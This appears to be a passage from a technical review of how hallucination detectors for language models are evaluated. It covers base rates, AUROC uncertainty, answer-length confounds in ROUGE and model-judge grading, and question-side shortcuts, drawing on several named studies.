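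|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.85 (0.50) | 0.85 (0.50) | 0.85 (0.50) |
| Average precision | 0.18 (0.02) | 0.85 (0.50) | 0.99 (0.93) |
| Accuracy | 89% (98%) | 74% (50%) | 59% (93%) |
| F1 | 0.18 (0.04) | 0.68 (0.67) | 0.72 (0.96) |
| Share of warnings that are right | 10% (2%) | 85% (50%) | 99% (93%) |

With 20 wrong claims, the detector has a respectable AUROC, but nine out of ten of its warnings are false, and its 89% accuracy is lower than it would be if it never gave a warning. With 930 wrong claims, its average precision is almost perfect, but random guessing would score 0.93.

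The middle column shows the risk of relying on balanced test sets. Balanced sets make AUROC more stable, but the share of correct warnings measured on them applies only to a chatbot that is wrong half the time. A detector whose warnings are 85% correct in a balanced test could give users mostly false warnings if the chatbot rarely makes mistakes.

### How rare errors widen the interval

The expected AUROC does not depend on the share of errors, but its uncertainty does. With 20 errors among 1,000 claims, a standard approximation puts the 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.85 at about ±0.11. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 0.96, which covers both a mediocre detector and an excellent one. With 500 errors among 1,000 claims, the interval is about ±0.02.

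The width of the interval depends largely on whichever group is smaller, the correct claims or the errors. Adding 9,000 correct claims to the test with 20 errors would leave the interval at about ±0.11. Narrowing it to ±0.05 would take about 90 errors, which requires 4,500 claims if 2% are wrong.

These calculations treat every claim as independent, which understates the uncertainty for long answers. At 30 claims per answer, 1,000 claims come from about 33 answers. If all 20 errors are in five of those answers, and the detector gives errors in the same answer nearly identical scores, the test provides little more information than one with five errors, and the interval widens to about ±0.21.

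Researchers often estimate confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which draws many new test sets from the original one and measures how much the score varies. For long answers, they should draw whole answers instead of single claims, so that related errors stay together.

### Extreme base rates in HalluScan

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compares six detection methods on three sets of questions: TruthfulQA; Natural Questions, which has real Google searches; and ARC-Challenge, which has multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Four small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, each answered 50 questions from every set. None of the sets is long-form, so the differences in base rate come from the questions and how well the models could answer them.

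| Question set | Hallucinated answers | F1 from flagging everything | Average F1 of the six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 186 of 200 (93%) | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Natural Questions | 74% | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| ARC-Challenge | 5 of 200 (2.5%) | 0.05 | 0.19 |

The F1 scores in the last column use thresholds that Cherif chose for each question set. The detectors score far higher on TruthfulQA than on ARC-Challenge, but they do better on ARC-Challenge relative to the F1 score from flagging every answer. Their average scores on TruthfulQA and Natural Questions are below that baseline.

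The base rate does not affect the AUROC of an uninformed detector, but an AUROC estimated from only five errors is imprecise. On ARC-Challenge, self-consistency, which measures how well several sampled answers agree, scored 0.932. Cherif gives a bootstrap interval of 0.883 to 0.976 and advises caution because there are only five errors. The interval is probably much too narrow, since a bootstrap can only resample those same five errors. The approximation used above gives about ±0.15.

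All five errors also came from one model, SmolLM2-1.7B. The other three models made no errors on ARC-Challenge, so 18 of the study's 72 combinations of method, model and question set have no AUROC. Self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.778 on SmolLM2's answers alone. The pooled AUROC is higher because it also compares SmolLM2's errors with correct answers from the other models. A method can do well in that comparison just by giving SmolLM2's answers higher scores than the other models' answers.

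It is surprising that three models this small answered 150 hard science questions without a mistake. Cherif describes an automatic measure of answer quality that compares each answer with the reference answer. If the hallucination labels rely on the same matching, loose criteria could be marking wrong answers as correct.

Cherif writes that the high hallucination rate on TruthfulQA provides plenty of examples for telling the classes apart, but the test has only 14 correct answers, three to four per model on average. The study's highest single score, 0.915, comes from one model on this set. With so few correct answers, the best of the 24 TruthfulQA scores would be around 0.8 even if every detector guessed independently.

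Small samples also make it hard to interpret scores below 0.5. Cherif reversed the scores of three methods, including semantic entropy, after finding that they tended to rate correct answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. On ARC-Challenge, this changed semantic entropy's AUROC from 0.30 to 0.70, which Cherif takes as evidence of real detection ability. With five errors, a detector that guesses at random would score at least that far from 0.5 about one time in eight. Whether a high score indicates an error needs to be decided from theory or separate data, because reversing low scores after seeing the labels can make chance results look like detection ability.

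### Current error shares and harder prompts

The base rates in these two studies are weak evidence about current chatbots. On PreciseWikiQA's short questions, Agnimo and colleagues counted 86% to 93% of the attempted answers as wrong. They used only three models, all from 2023, because one of their other datasets has human labels only for answers from older models.

On LongWiki, 74% to 89% of the same models' answers counted as errors, while on average 58% to 73% of the claims in an answer lacked support. The two ranges describe the same answers, so comparing error shares across studies requires checking what each study counts. Both ranges also depend on the evidence, which here comes only from Wikipedia.

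More capable models have to be tested with harder prompts. *HalluHard* (2026) argues that many hallucination benchmarks saturate quickly as models improve. Its benchmark contains 950 multi-turn conversations on law, research, medicine and coding, meant to resemble open-ended use while keeping the answers checkable.

Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search. With web search, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-thinking each hallucinated in about 30% of cases. Newer models have since replaced both and may well hallucinate less, but the results show that frontier models in early 2026 could still make many errors on harder prompts.

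*HalluHard* tests models rather than detectors, but error shares in this range would also suit tests of detectors. If 300 of 1,000 independent claims were wrong, the confidence interval around an AUROC of 0.85 would be about ±0.03. But claims in later turns of a conversation often depend on earlier ones, so a bootstrap should resample whole conversations.

Answers to harder prompts are also harder to grade. Legal and medical details can be difficult to confirm, and a higher rate of false flags would cancel some of the benefit of having more real errors. Web search probably changes the kind of error too. A model can still misread search results or cite a source for a claim the source does not contain, and a detector that measures gaps in the model's knowledge may miss those mistakes.

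## When answer length drives both the grade and the detector

If longer answers get higher hallucination scores and worse grades because of their length, the detector's AUROC rises even when neither the scores nor the grades reflect the truth. These length-related errors break the independence assumption behind the ceilings calculated earlier, so the measured AUROC can be too high instead of too low.

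Sequence probability, the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, falls with every token. Many short-form tests take their labels from ROUGE-L F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. It is based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The score is twice the number of words in that series, divided by the total number of words in both texts. Answers that score below a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5, count as hallucinated.

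Suppose the question is who painted The Night Watch and the reference answer is "Rembrandt van Rijn". One model gives exactly those three words, and another writes 25: "The Dutch artist Rembrandt van Rijn painted The Night Watch in 1642 for a militia company, and it now hangs in the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam." For simplicity, each word in the table counts as one token with a probability of 0.9.

| Measure | 3-word answer | 25-word answer |
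|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Perplexity | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| ROUGE-L precision | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Label at a threshold of 0.3 | Correct | Hallucinated |

Both answers are right, but the longer one has a tenth of the sequence probability and fails the test. A detector based on sequence probability would get credit for flagging that correct answer as a hallucination. With this three-word reference, every correct answer of more than 17 words fails, and with a one-word reference, six words are enough to fail.

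ROUGE can also mark wrong short answers as correct. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of hallucination detectors, gives the example of a model answering "23 episodes" when the reference is "24 episodes". Half the words match, so F1 is 0.5 and the answer passes a threshold of 0.3. This error also raises the score of a detector that favours short answers.

An overlap grader will also make a detector look worse than it is if the detector's hallucination scores fall as answers get longer. Santilli and colleagues found that several detectors' scores correlate with length, some positively and some negatively. Length can affect even semantic entropy, because the standard version sums sequence probabilities to weight its groups of answers.

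### Seven graders on the same answers

Santilli and colleagues varied only the grader to test how much that choice matters. Four models with about 7 billion parameters (Falcon, Qwen2.5 and two versions of Mistral) gave one-sentence answers to questions from four datasets. The researchers applied eight detection methods and seven graders to these answers. Some graders count shared words, as ROUGE does, and others compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Two graders, a prompted Qwen2.5-72B and the much smaller AlignScore, use language models to compare the answer with the reference.

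The detectors' ranking changed with the grader, and sequence probability, perplexity and probes moved the most. The researchers also tested answer length, in tokens or characters, as a detector. Length was competitive with real detectors under the overlap and embedding graders but came last under the model-based ones. They suggest this may explain why sequence probability ranked so high in LM-Polygraph, an earlier benchmark.

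To find out which graders to trust, they had four human annotators label each of 450 answers. The two model-based graders agreed most closely with the annotators, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1, which passes an answer only if it contains the whole reference. Detector rankings were also more stable across these three graders than across the rest.

Recall does not depend on the length of the answer, but it can accept an answer that names more than one candidate. "Rembrandt van Rijn or Frans Hals" would pass because it contains the reference, even though the model has not chosen between the two painters.

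Many of the other graders' errors came from their thresholds. Published studies have used ROUGE F1 thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0. The best threshold varied between datasets and depended heavily on how wordy the answers were. In the worst cases, a grader gave nearly every answer the same label and showed no agreement with people.

### From ROUGE to a model judge

*The Illusion of Progress* reports a similar comparison with numbers for each detector. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered 3,600 to 4,200 questions from each of NQ-Open (real Google searches), TriviaQA and SQuAD. The prompt included an instruction to answer as briefly as possible, with either no examples or five examples of short answers. One set of labels came from ROUGE-L F1 with a threshold of 0.3, and the other came from GPT-4o-mini, which was given the reference answers.

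The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three datasets. Eigenscore measures how widely the model's activations vary across ten sampled answers. The detectors in the last two rows use only length, either the length of the answer itself or the average length of the ten samples.

| Method | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge | Llama, judge, five examples | Mistral, judge, five examples |
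|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 | 0.746 | 0.694 |
| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Mean length of samples | 0.780 | 0.680 | 0.864 | 0.645 | 0.721 | 0.713 |

When the prompt contains no examples and answers are graded with ROUGE, answer length detects hallucinations better than all six detectors in the study, for both models. It loses most of that advantage when the judge grades the answers instead.

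The paper's most quoted result is a 45.9% drop for perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, where the AUROC falls from 0.852 under ROUGE to 0.584 under the judge. The researchers calculated that percentage relative to the lower score, and the drop is 31% relative to the higher one. Neither percentage accounts for the 0.5 a detector gets by guessing. Perplexity lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing.

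The paper's results only partly support its conclusion that all methods drop steeply under the judge. On Llama, perplexity and semantic entropy scored slightly higher under the judge than under ROUGE.

The detectors' scores fell more on Mistral's answers because ROUGE rejected so many correct ones. Without examples in the prompt, ROUGE passed 7.8% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers and the judge passed 39.0%, so ROUGE rejected at least four fifths of the answers the judge accepted. For Llama with five examples, ROUGE passed 28.1% and the judge passed 29.2%, and the detectors' average scores under the two graders were also much closer.

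The fixed threshold probably caused much of this problem. Without a threshold, ROUGE scores predicted the judge's labels with an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral when the prompt had no examples. That was better than BERTScore, BLEU and the two other automatic metrics in the comparison.

A grader's bias can also mislead researchers developing a new detector. The team adapted eRank, a measure that estimates how many independent directions the model's activations use. It scored 0.925 on Mistral's NQ-Open answers under ROUGE but 0.678 under the judge. The researchers present eRank as a warning, but comparing it with a length baseline would have shown the problem earlier, because length alone scored 0.934 under ROUGE.

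#### Reasons for caution about these scores

None of the 216 AUROCs in the full results is below 0.5, although 12 lie between 0.50 and 0.52. Detectors that weak should fall below 0.5 about as often as above it. The researchers may have reversed every score that came out below 0.5, which would raise the same problem as in the HalluScan study.

If they did, perplexity's 0.852 could mean that answers that failed ROUGE had lower perplexity than those that passed. This would fit the reported correlation of −0.42 between perplexity and length for Mistral. High perplexity is supposed to indicate an error, so we would then learn little about perplexity as a detector from the drop from 0.852.

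The human check of the two graders is also hard to interpret. Three annotators labelled 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers, which the researchers say they chose because ROUGE and the judge disagreed. The annotators agreed with 74% of the judge's flags and 40% of ROUGE's. A sample selected for disagreement can't show how often either grader errs on ordinary answers.

The reported numbers also conflict with that description of the sample. If two graders disagree on every answer, exactly one of them flags each wrong answer, so the shares of wrong answers they flag must add up to 1. The paper reports 0.957 for each grader, so the sample must have included many answers on which they agreed.

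#### The repetition test

The researchers also duplicated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds words but no new claims. With ROUGE labels, AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four. On SQuAD it rose from 0.842 to 0.948 and on TriviaQA from 0.843 to 0.919.

The likely reason is that repetition makes ROUGE's labels depend even more on length. Repeating "Rembrandt van Rijn" four more times gives 15 words and an F1 of 0.33, which still passes. Repeating "Painter Rembrandt van Rijn" four more times gives 20 words and an F1 of 0.26, which fails. Only the shortest correct answers still pass, so any detector whose scores follow length will appear to improve.

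It isn't clear which detector produced these numbers. The starting scores on NQ-Open and TriviaQA match perplexity's, but perplexity scored only 0.516 on SQuAD in the main results. The same test with the judge's labels would have been a useful control, because repetition should leave most of those labels unchanged.

### Why the studies disagree about length

Santilli and colleagues found that answer length was the worst detection method under model judges, while *The Illusion of Progress* describes it as competitive with sophisticated detectors. The two studies share several datasets and one version of Mistral-7B, but other differences between them could affect the result.

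| | Santilli and colleagues | *The Illusion of Progress* |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | One brief but complete sentence | As brief as possible, with or without five examples |
| Models | Falcon-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, two versions of Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B |
| SQuAD questions | With the source passage | Without it |
| Judge | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o-mini |
| Length baselines | Tokens or characters in one answer | Length of one answer, and the mean and spread of ten |
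| Other methods | Include probes trained on labelled answers | No trained detectors |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as competitive. Across the 12 combinations of model, dataset and prompt in *The Illusion of Progress*, a length baseline beat semantic entropy only once when the judge graded the answers, by 0.007, and tied with it once. The methods that length did beat were mostly weaker ones, some of them close to chance. Length could therefore rank last among stronger detectors even if its own score stayed the same.

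The extra baselines also use more than length. They take the mean or spread of ten lengths, which requires ten sampled answers, as semantic entropy does, and widely varying lengths may indicate that the model is giving different answers. The length of a single answer is the fairer comparison with the other study, and its score averaged between 0.64 and 0.69 under the judge.

The prompt probably also affects whether answer length varies with the model's confidence. If every answer has to be a complete sentence, confident and doubtful answers may be about equally long. But a model asked to be brief may give only a name when it knows the answer and a longer explanation when it doesn't.

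Refusals increase this contrast. *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations, and "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than a name. With five examples in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions, about 27% of its wrong answers. But refusals can't be the whole explanation, because they made up only about 5% of Mistral's wrong answers, and the length of a single answer still scored almost as well on the same questions, at 0.664 compared with 0.686 for Llama.

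Agnimo and colleagues provide a third result for short answers graded by a model judge. On PreciseWikiQA, where they excluded refusals, token count had an average AUROC of 0.61, and the best detector scored 0.75. Together, the studies suggest that length is a weak but real sign of error in short answers, and that overlap graders make it look much stronger than it is.

### When longer answers really are worse

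Length is a real sign of error if longer answers are wrong more often even when the labels are correct, but an artefact if answers are mislabelled because they are long. *The Illusion of Progress* finds that wrong answers tend to be longer even with the judge's labels. The researchers suggest that models add supporting detail to keep a false answer coherent, and that one mistake leads to others.

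The same pattern can arise when a whole answer gets one label, because a longer answer has more chances to contain an error. Agnimo and colleagues examined this in RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked every passage of an answer that the supplied source text did not support. An answer counts as hallucinated if it contains at least one marked passage. RAGTruth tests faithfulness to a source rather than world knowledge, but it is useful here because its answers vary widely in length and its labels come from people.

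For Llama-2-13B, the share of hallucinated answers rose from 0.27 in the shortest fifth to 0.85 in the longest. Token count had an AUROC of 0.75 over the whole set, higher than any of the 46 uncertainty scores in the study. To produce this rise if every claim had the same independent chance of being wrong, the longest answers would need about six times as many claims as the shortest. The mix of tasks may also contribute, because RAGTruth combines summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of data, and a task that calls for longer answers may also be harder.

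Within each fifth, token count performed close to chance, with an average AUROC of 0.54 to 0.57. Scores this low are expected even if length predicts error, because answers in the same fifth have similar lengths. If the hallucination rate rose steadily with length from 0.27 to 0.85, a detector using only an answer's fifth would score about 0.74 across all answers, while token count would score only about 0.55 to 0.6 within each fifth. The observed values are close to what this steady rise would produce.

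The within-group scores are more useful for judging other detectors, because a detector that does well within a group must use something besides length. On Mistral-7B's answers, sequence probability scored between 0.64 and 0.75 in all five groups. On both Llama-2 models' answers, it scored near or below chance within the groups, but 0.63 on Llama-2-13B's answers overall. Most of that 0.63 probably came from length. Perplexity, which corrects for length, scored only 0.35 on the same answers.

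AttentionScore adds up a measure of how strongly each token attends to itself, so its total tends to grow with length. Its overall AUROC for Llama-2-13B was 0.69, below the length baseline. But its AUROC within the five groups ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 and improved as answers got longer, so it carried information beyond length in the longer answers.

Whether a long answer suggests hallucination also depends on how a test treats refusals. Another of the tasks asks about things that don't exist, and the correct response is to say so. Using length as the detector gave an AUROC of 0.87 for Llama-2-13B on this task because the model's refusals were usually shorter than its invented descriptions. In a trivia test that counts refusals as wrong, a refusal is often longer than an answer. A detector that learns to use length from one of these tests could fail badly on the other.

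### Biases that model judges may share with detectors

Replacing ROUGE with a model judge removes most of the length bias, but a judge can have other biases. Santilli and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that vocabulary or writing style could affect both a judge and a detector that relies on the model's stated confidence. For example, the detector might give a confidently worded false answer a low hallucination score, and the judge might be more likely to mark it correct.

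They also warn that using the same language model as both judge and detector could inflate the detector's score, although only slightly if the judge rarely errs. Chen and colleagues found a large effect of this kind when they scored one version of a judge against labels from another version.

A judge from the same family as the answering model is a less direct problem. If the judge is too lenient towards models in its own family, it will pass more hallucinations. This favours one detector over another only if that detector also gives lower scores to the wrongly passed answers, or if the researchers pool answers from several models and the detector's scores differ between them.

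There is little evidence on family bias. All 450 human-labelled answers in the study by Santilli and colleagues came from Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge was the larger Qwen2.5-72B. The judge's good agreement with human labels therefore doesn't show that it grades answers from Falcon or Mistral equally well.

Two of the three models that Agnimo and colleagues tested are Llama models, and so is their main judge. Their second judge, a Qwen model, labelled fewer of the long answers as hallucinated. If the Llama judge strongly favoured Llama models, we would expect the Qwen judge to label more. But the Qwen judge may be more lenient in general, which could mask a smaller bias in the Llama judge.

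In *The Illusion of Progress*, the judge's prompt opens with an instruction to answer "as briefly as possible", apparently carried over from the prompt for the answering models. This could make the judge less tolerant of long answers, although the worked examples that follow include a wordy correct answer, which should reduce the risk.

### From one sentence to several paragraphs

The ROUGE problem mostly doesn't apply to long-form tests, because an answer of several paragraphs has no short reference to compare it with. Scoring claims or entities separately also removes much of the effect of total length, though length can still affect the results in other ways.

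Judges of short answers usually ignore extra details. Santilli and colleagues instructed their annotators to compare each answer with the reference, without using their own knowledge or doing research. If the 25-word answer above wrongly dated the painting to 1652, it would still count as correct, but a long-form grader would check the date and find the error. Extra words are therefore more likely to add errors that count against the answer in a long-form test, so length may be a stronger sign of error there than the one-sentence studies suggest.

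Entities also vary in length, which could affect the token entropy scores of Obeso and colleagues. Each score depends on the least certain token, and a longer phrase has more chances to contain an uncertain one. If false items tend to have longer marked spans, as some false relations did, part of entropy's measured detection performance comes from length alone.

Position in the answer can have a similar effect. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that accuracy fell from the first requested fact to the fifth. A detector would do better than chance on such data just because its scores rose through a long answer. Graders could also make more errors later in an answer, where they have more context to track.

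### How to check for length effects

Researchers can easily add a length-only baseline by scoring each item by its number of tokens and reporting the AUROC next to those of the detectors. The baseline should use the same unit as the test, so a study of entities needs the length of each entity, not of the whole answer. Researchers should also decide in advance to treat longer items as more likely to be hallucinated, because reversing the score afterwards would hide cases in which shorter items are the more likely ones.

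Part of a detector's score may still come from length even if it beats this baseline, and a detector that falls short of the baseline may still be useful. Calculating AUROC within groups of items of similar length helps with both problems. Researchers can report the results for each group separately or as an average. They can also group claims in long answers by their position in the answer.

Each length band needs enough right and wrong answers. Splitting RAGTruth's 1,959 answers from Llama-2-13B into fifths by length puts about 390 in each, and only about 60 in the longest fifth are free of hallucinations. An AUROC of 0.70 in that fifth would have a 95% interval of roughly ±0.06. Smaller studies may have to use only two or three bands, which control for length less well.

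Neither check can show whether the labels are wrong, so a second grader is necessary. It should label the same answers but work differently from the first, because two versions of one model may share their errors. If the detectors' ranking changes, at least one grader's errors are probably related to the detectors' scores. Human labels on a random sample of answers can then help show which grader's errors are responsible. The sample should be random because selecting answers on which the graders disagree would make both look less reliable than they are.

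Researchers can also test a grader for length bias without running a detector, by giving it the same correct answer in 3 words and in 25. If the label changes, the grader is responding to the wording.

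## How question style raises or lowers scores

Tests of hallucination detectors pool answers to many questions, and models get some kinds of question wrong far more often than others. A detector can use this difference to do better on the test without checking any answers. In an invented example, a model gets 10 of 100 easy questions wrong and 80 of 100 hard ones. A detector that knows only each question's type gives every answer to a hard question a score of 1 and every answer to an easy question a score of 0.

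| Wrong answer to | Right answer to | Pairs | Credit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hard question | An easy question | 80 × 90 = 7,200 | 1 |
| A hard question | A hard question | 80 × 20 = 1,600 | 0.5 (tie) |
| An easy question | An easy question | 10 × 90 = 900 | 0.5 (tie) |
| An easy question | A hard question | 10 × 20 = 200 | 0 |

The detector earns 8,450 points from 9,900 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. Within each question type, every pair is a tie, so the detector's AUROC is 0.5. Suppose a second detector scores 0.75 within each type, and its scores do not shift between types. Its pooled AUROC is also 0.75, so it ranks below the first detector, even though only the second separates right answers from wrong ones on questions of the same type.

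Pooling subjects can also lower a score. Suppose a detector ranks answers perfectly within mathematics and within history, but scores every mathematics answer higher than every history answer. If the two subjects are equally large and half the answers in each are wrong, half of all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer mix the subjects. The detector orders only half of those mixed pairs correctly, so its pooled AUROC is 0.75.

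Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, observed this effect with Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model right and wrong answers to multiplication problems, history questions about the year of an event, and word-counting tasks. A measure of how widely the model's activations spread scored 0.92 on multiplication, 0.69 on history and 0.53 on counting, but only 0.57 on all three together. The expected pooled score is also 0.57 if the three subjects are equally large and the measure is at chance when comparing a right answer from one subject with a wrong answer from another.

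The researchers largely removed the effect by comparing each response with copies in which they changed the number slightly. On the smallest errors, the pooled score rose from 0.56 to 0.96. But they created the wrong answers by altering correct numbers, and they reported the score from the best of the model's 32 layers, so natural errors would probably give lower scores. The method also needs plausible alternatives to each answer, which are easier to produce for numbers than for names.

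### What the question alone gives away

In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) propose the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE), a measure of how much a detector could gain from the question. sBERT, a small text model with 22.7 million parameters, turns each question into a list of numbers. A classifier then learns to predict from these numbers which questions Llama-3-8B answers correctly. The AQE is the classifier's AUROC on new questions.

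The researchers also trained a probe with the same architecture on Llama's own activations, taken just before the model begins its answer. They subtracted the AQE from this probe's AUROC and interpreted the remainder as the model's awareness of its own knowledge.

The researchers tested four datasets in detail. ParaRel turns simple facts into prompts, Mintaka contains trivia questions written by crowd workers, and HotpotQA's questions require combining facts. Explain, which the researchers built, asks for an explanation of a named person, place, book or other subject. The last two columns give the scores after the researchers removed some of the clues in the questions.

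| Dataset | Question text (AQE) | Probe | Change to the test | Question text after the change | Probe after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.89 | Test subjects absent from training | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Mintaka | 0.67 | 0.77 | Same, and no yes/no or numerical questions | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| HotpotQA | 0.70 | 0.81 | No yes/no or two-option questions | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Explain | 0.69 | 0.85 | Test subjects absent from training | 0.62 | 0.69 |

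In the original tests, the question text alone achieves 56% to 84% of the probe's lead over guessing, with the highest share on ParaRel. For HotpotQA, the paper also gives an AQE of 0.68, which may be a copying error because it matches the figure for another dataset, HaluEval. Using 0.68 would change the share only slightly.

Some of the clues are as simple as the type of question. Llama got 73% of Mintaka's yes/no questions right but only 40% of its numerical ones. Other clues come from grading errors. For the ParaRel question about what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in, the only accepted answer is "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. If the grader often marks correct answers to questions of this form as wrong, a classifier can learn to expect a "wrong" label for all such questions and get credit for predicting the grader's mistakes.

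Subtracting one AUROC from another can understate what a probe adds, because scores near the top of the scale have less room to improve. On ParaRel the difference is only 0.06, but raising 0.83 to 0.89 would take a second signal that scores about 0.78 by itself, if the two signals were independent and all scores followed bell curves of equal width. It is therefore more useful to report the AQE as a baseline beside the probe's score than to subtract it.

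Seo and colleagues also argue that the AQE involves no information about Llama. The classifier's inputs contain none, but its training labels record Llama's successes and failures. The classifier can therefore learn that Llama is weak on one subject and strong on another, though it has no information about how Llama processes a particular question.

The changed tests are harder because the probe loses its clues and also has to work on unfamiliar subjects. A simpler detector did better. It uses the probabilities of Llama's leading candidates for the first token when Llama is asked to answer in one word. On ParaRel it scored 0.69 before the change and 0.73 after it, compared with the probe's 0.70 after the change. On Explain it scored only about 0.62, perhaps because one word is a poor summary of a long answer.

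### Predicting an error before the answer exists

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of each question, averaged them separately for the questions the model went on to answer correctly and for the rest, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. The further a new question's activations lie along this direction, the more likely the model is to answer correctly.

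The baseline classifier reads only the question text and uses a much larger text model than sBERT. Both methods were trained on TriviaQA. The table shows how well they predicted errors on TriviaQA and on other datasets.

| Test questions | Llama-3.1-8B, question text | Llama-3.1-8B, activations | Llama-3.3-70B, question text | Llama-3.3-70B, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
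| Birth years of notable people | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Countries of cities | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

On TriviaQA, predictions from the question text were better than predictions from the activations for five of the six models. Predictions from the activations were better for all six models on birth years and cities, and for every model except Qwen2.5-7B on medals. This is fairly good evidence that the activations contain information more general than which trivia topics are difficult.

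No method scored much above 0.60 on GSM8K. Obeso and colleagues' probe did well on mathematics without being trained on it, but it was applied to finished answers, where a mistake in the working may be visible. A probe applied before the model answers can only predict whether a mistake is likely. The problems also differed, so when the probe was applied may not explain the whole difference in scores.

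Some of the successful predictions involve refusals. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and these responses lay at the extreme low end of the direction. A test that leaves out refusals would probably give lower scores for models that refuse often.

Some wrong answers also score highly. Mistral-7B gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882, and its activations indicated high confidence. That confidence may well have reflected Milne's fame, which makes a correct answer more likely but does not help to catch a wrong digit.

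### A shortcut or a kind of self-knowledge

A chatbot that recognises a hard question can search the web, warn the user or decline to answer. If users ask the kinds of question the detector learned from, predicting difficulty is a legitimate way to trigger these responses, and it matters little whether the prediction comes from the question's wording or the model's activations.

Relying on the question alone becomes a shortcut when researchers present a detector's test score as evidence that it checks answers. A detector that uses only the question gives the same rating to two different answers to that question, such as "1882" and "1892". It also gives every claim in a long answer the same rating, so it cannot show a reader which sentence to distrust.

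Saying that a model has self-knowledge is a stronger claim than saying it knows which questions are difficult, because self-knowledge implies that the model has better information about its own errors than an outsider does. Two studies found little sign of this. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own correctness and each other's on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Neither had an advantage in predicting itself, whether or not it saw the answers, and Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did.

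*Masked by Consensus* (2026) reports that on factual questions, probes on a model's own activations did only slightly better than probes on question embeddings. For two of three models, probes on a different model's activations did about as well as probes on the model's own. This may be because models tend to know the same well-documented facts. Questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong would be a stricter test, because a question's general difficulty can't predict which model will fail.

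The better transfer in *No Answer Needed* therefore doesn't prove self-knowledge. The activations may mainly indicate how familiar a name or fact is to language models in general. Such familiarity is still useful for predicting errors and is a better basis for a detector than the typical wording of a trivia set.

### Four styles of question

The four best-known question sets in this field affect scores in different ways.

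| Style | Likely effect on scores | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | Toward the top | Easy and hard questions are easy to tell apart |
| Questions that models have failed (SimpleQA) | Toward chance | Selection removes many of the easy questions |
| Questions that invite a popular falsehood (TruthfulQA) | Toward chance, especially for uncertainty scores | A model can be confident in a common error |
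| Requests for many specific details (LongFact) | Mostly toward chance | The prompt asks for facts the model barely knows |

On TriviaQA, a classifier can predict whether a model will answer correctly without seeing the answer, scoring between 0.76 and 0.85 across the six models in *No Answer Needed*. Obeso and colleagues probably strengthened this effect by dropping questions with mixed results, which makes correctness nearly a fixed property of each question. Part of their LoRA probe's 0.98 may come from recognising questions that the model reliably fails. A question-only baseline on the same set would show how much.

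SimpleQA's selection has the opposite effect. If we remove the easy questions from the example with 200 questions, the score of the detector that uses only question type drops from 0.85 to 0.5. SimpleQA's selection rule is milder, so differences in difficulty remain, especially for models that weren't used in the selection.

The best available evidence is the SimpleQA experiment described earlier, in which a probe stopped about 83% of wrong answers and 55% of right ones. If the probe's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC was roughly 0.7, far below the 0.98 on TriviaQA. The comparison is rough, but the drop is about as large as any that Obeso and colleagues found between short and long answers, which suggests that the choice of questions may matter as much as answer length.

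TruthfulQA's questions target common misconceptions, the kind of learned falsehood that uncertainty scores tend to miss. The nearest experimental evidence comes from *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), which tests detectors on models trained with a misleading correlation of adjustable strength. For example, a surname might usually, but not always, go with one nationality.

Several detectors did well when the correlation was zero, but at 0.9 most of them, including the linear probe, lost much of their precision. The same happened after the researchers fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B on synthetic facts. These results are for precision, so they do not translate directly into AUROC. On TruthfulQA itself, the HalluScan study had too few correct answers to measure the effect. TruthfulQA's unstable labels probably lower scores further.

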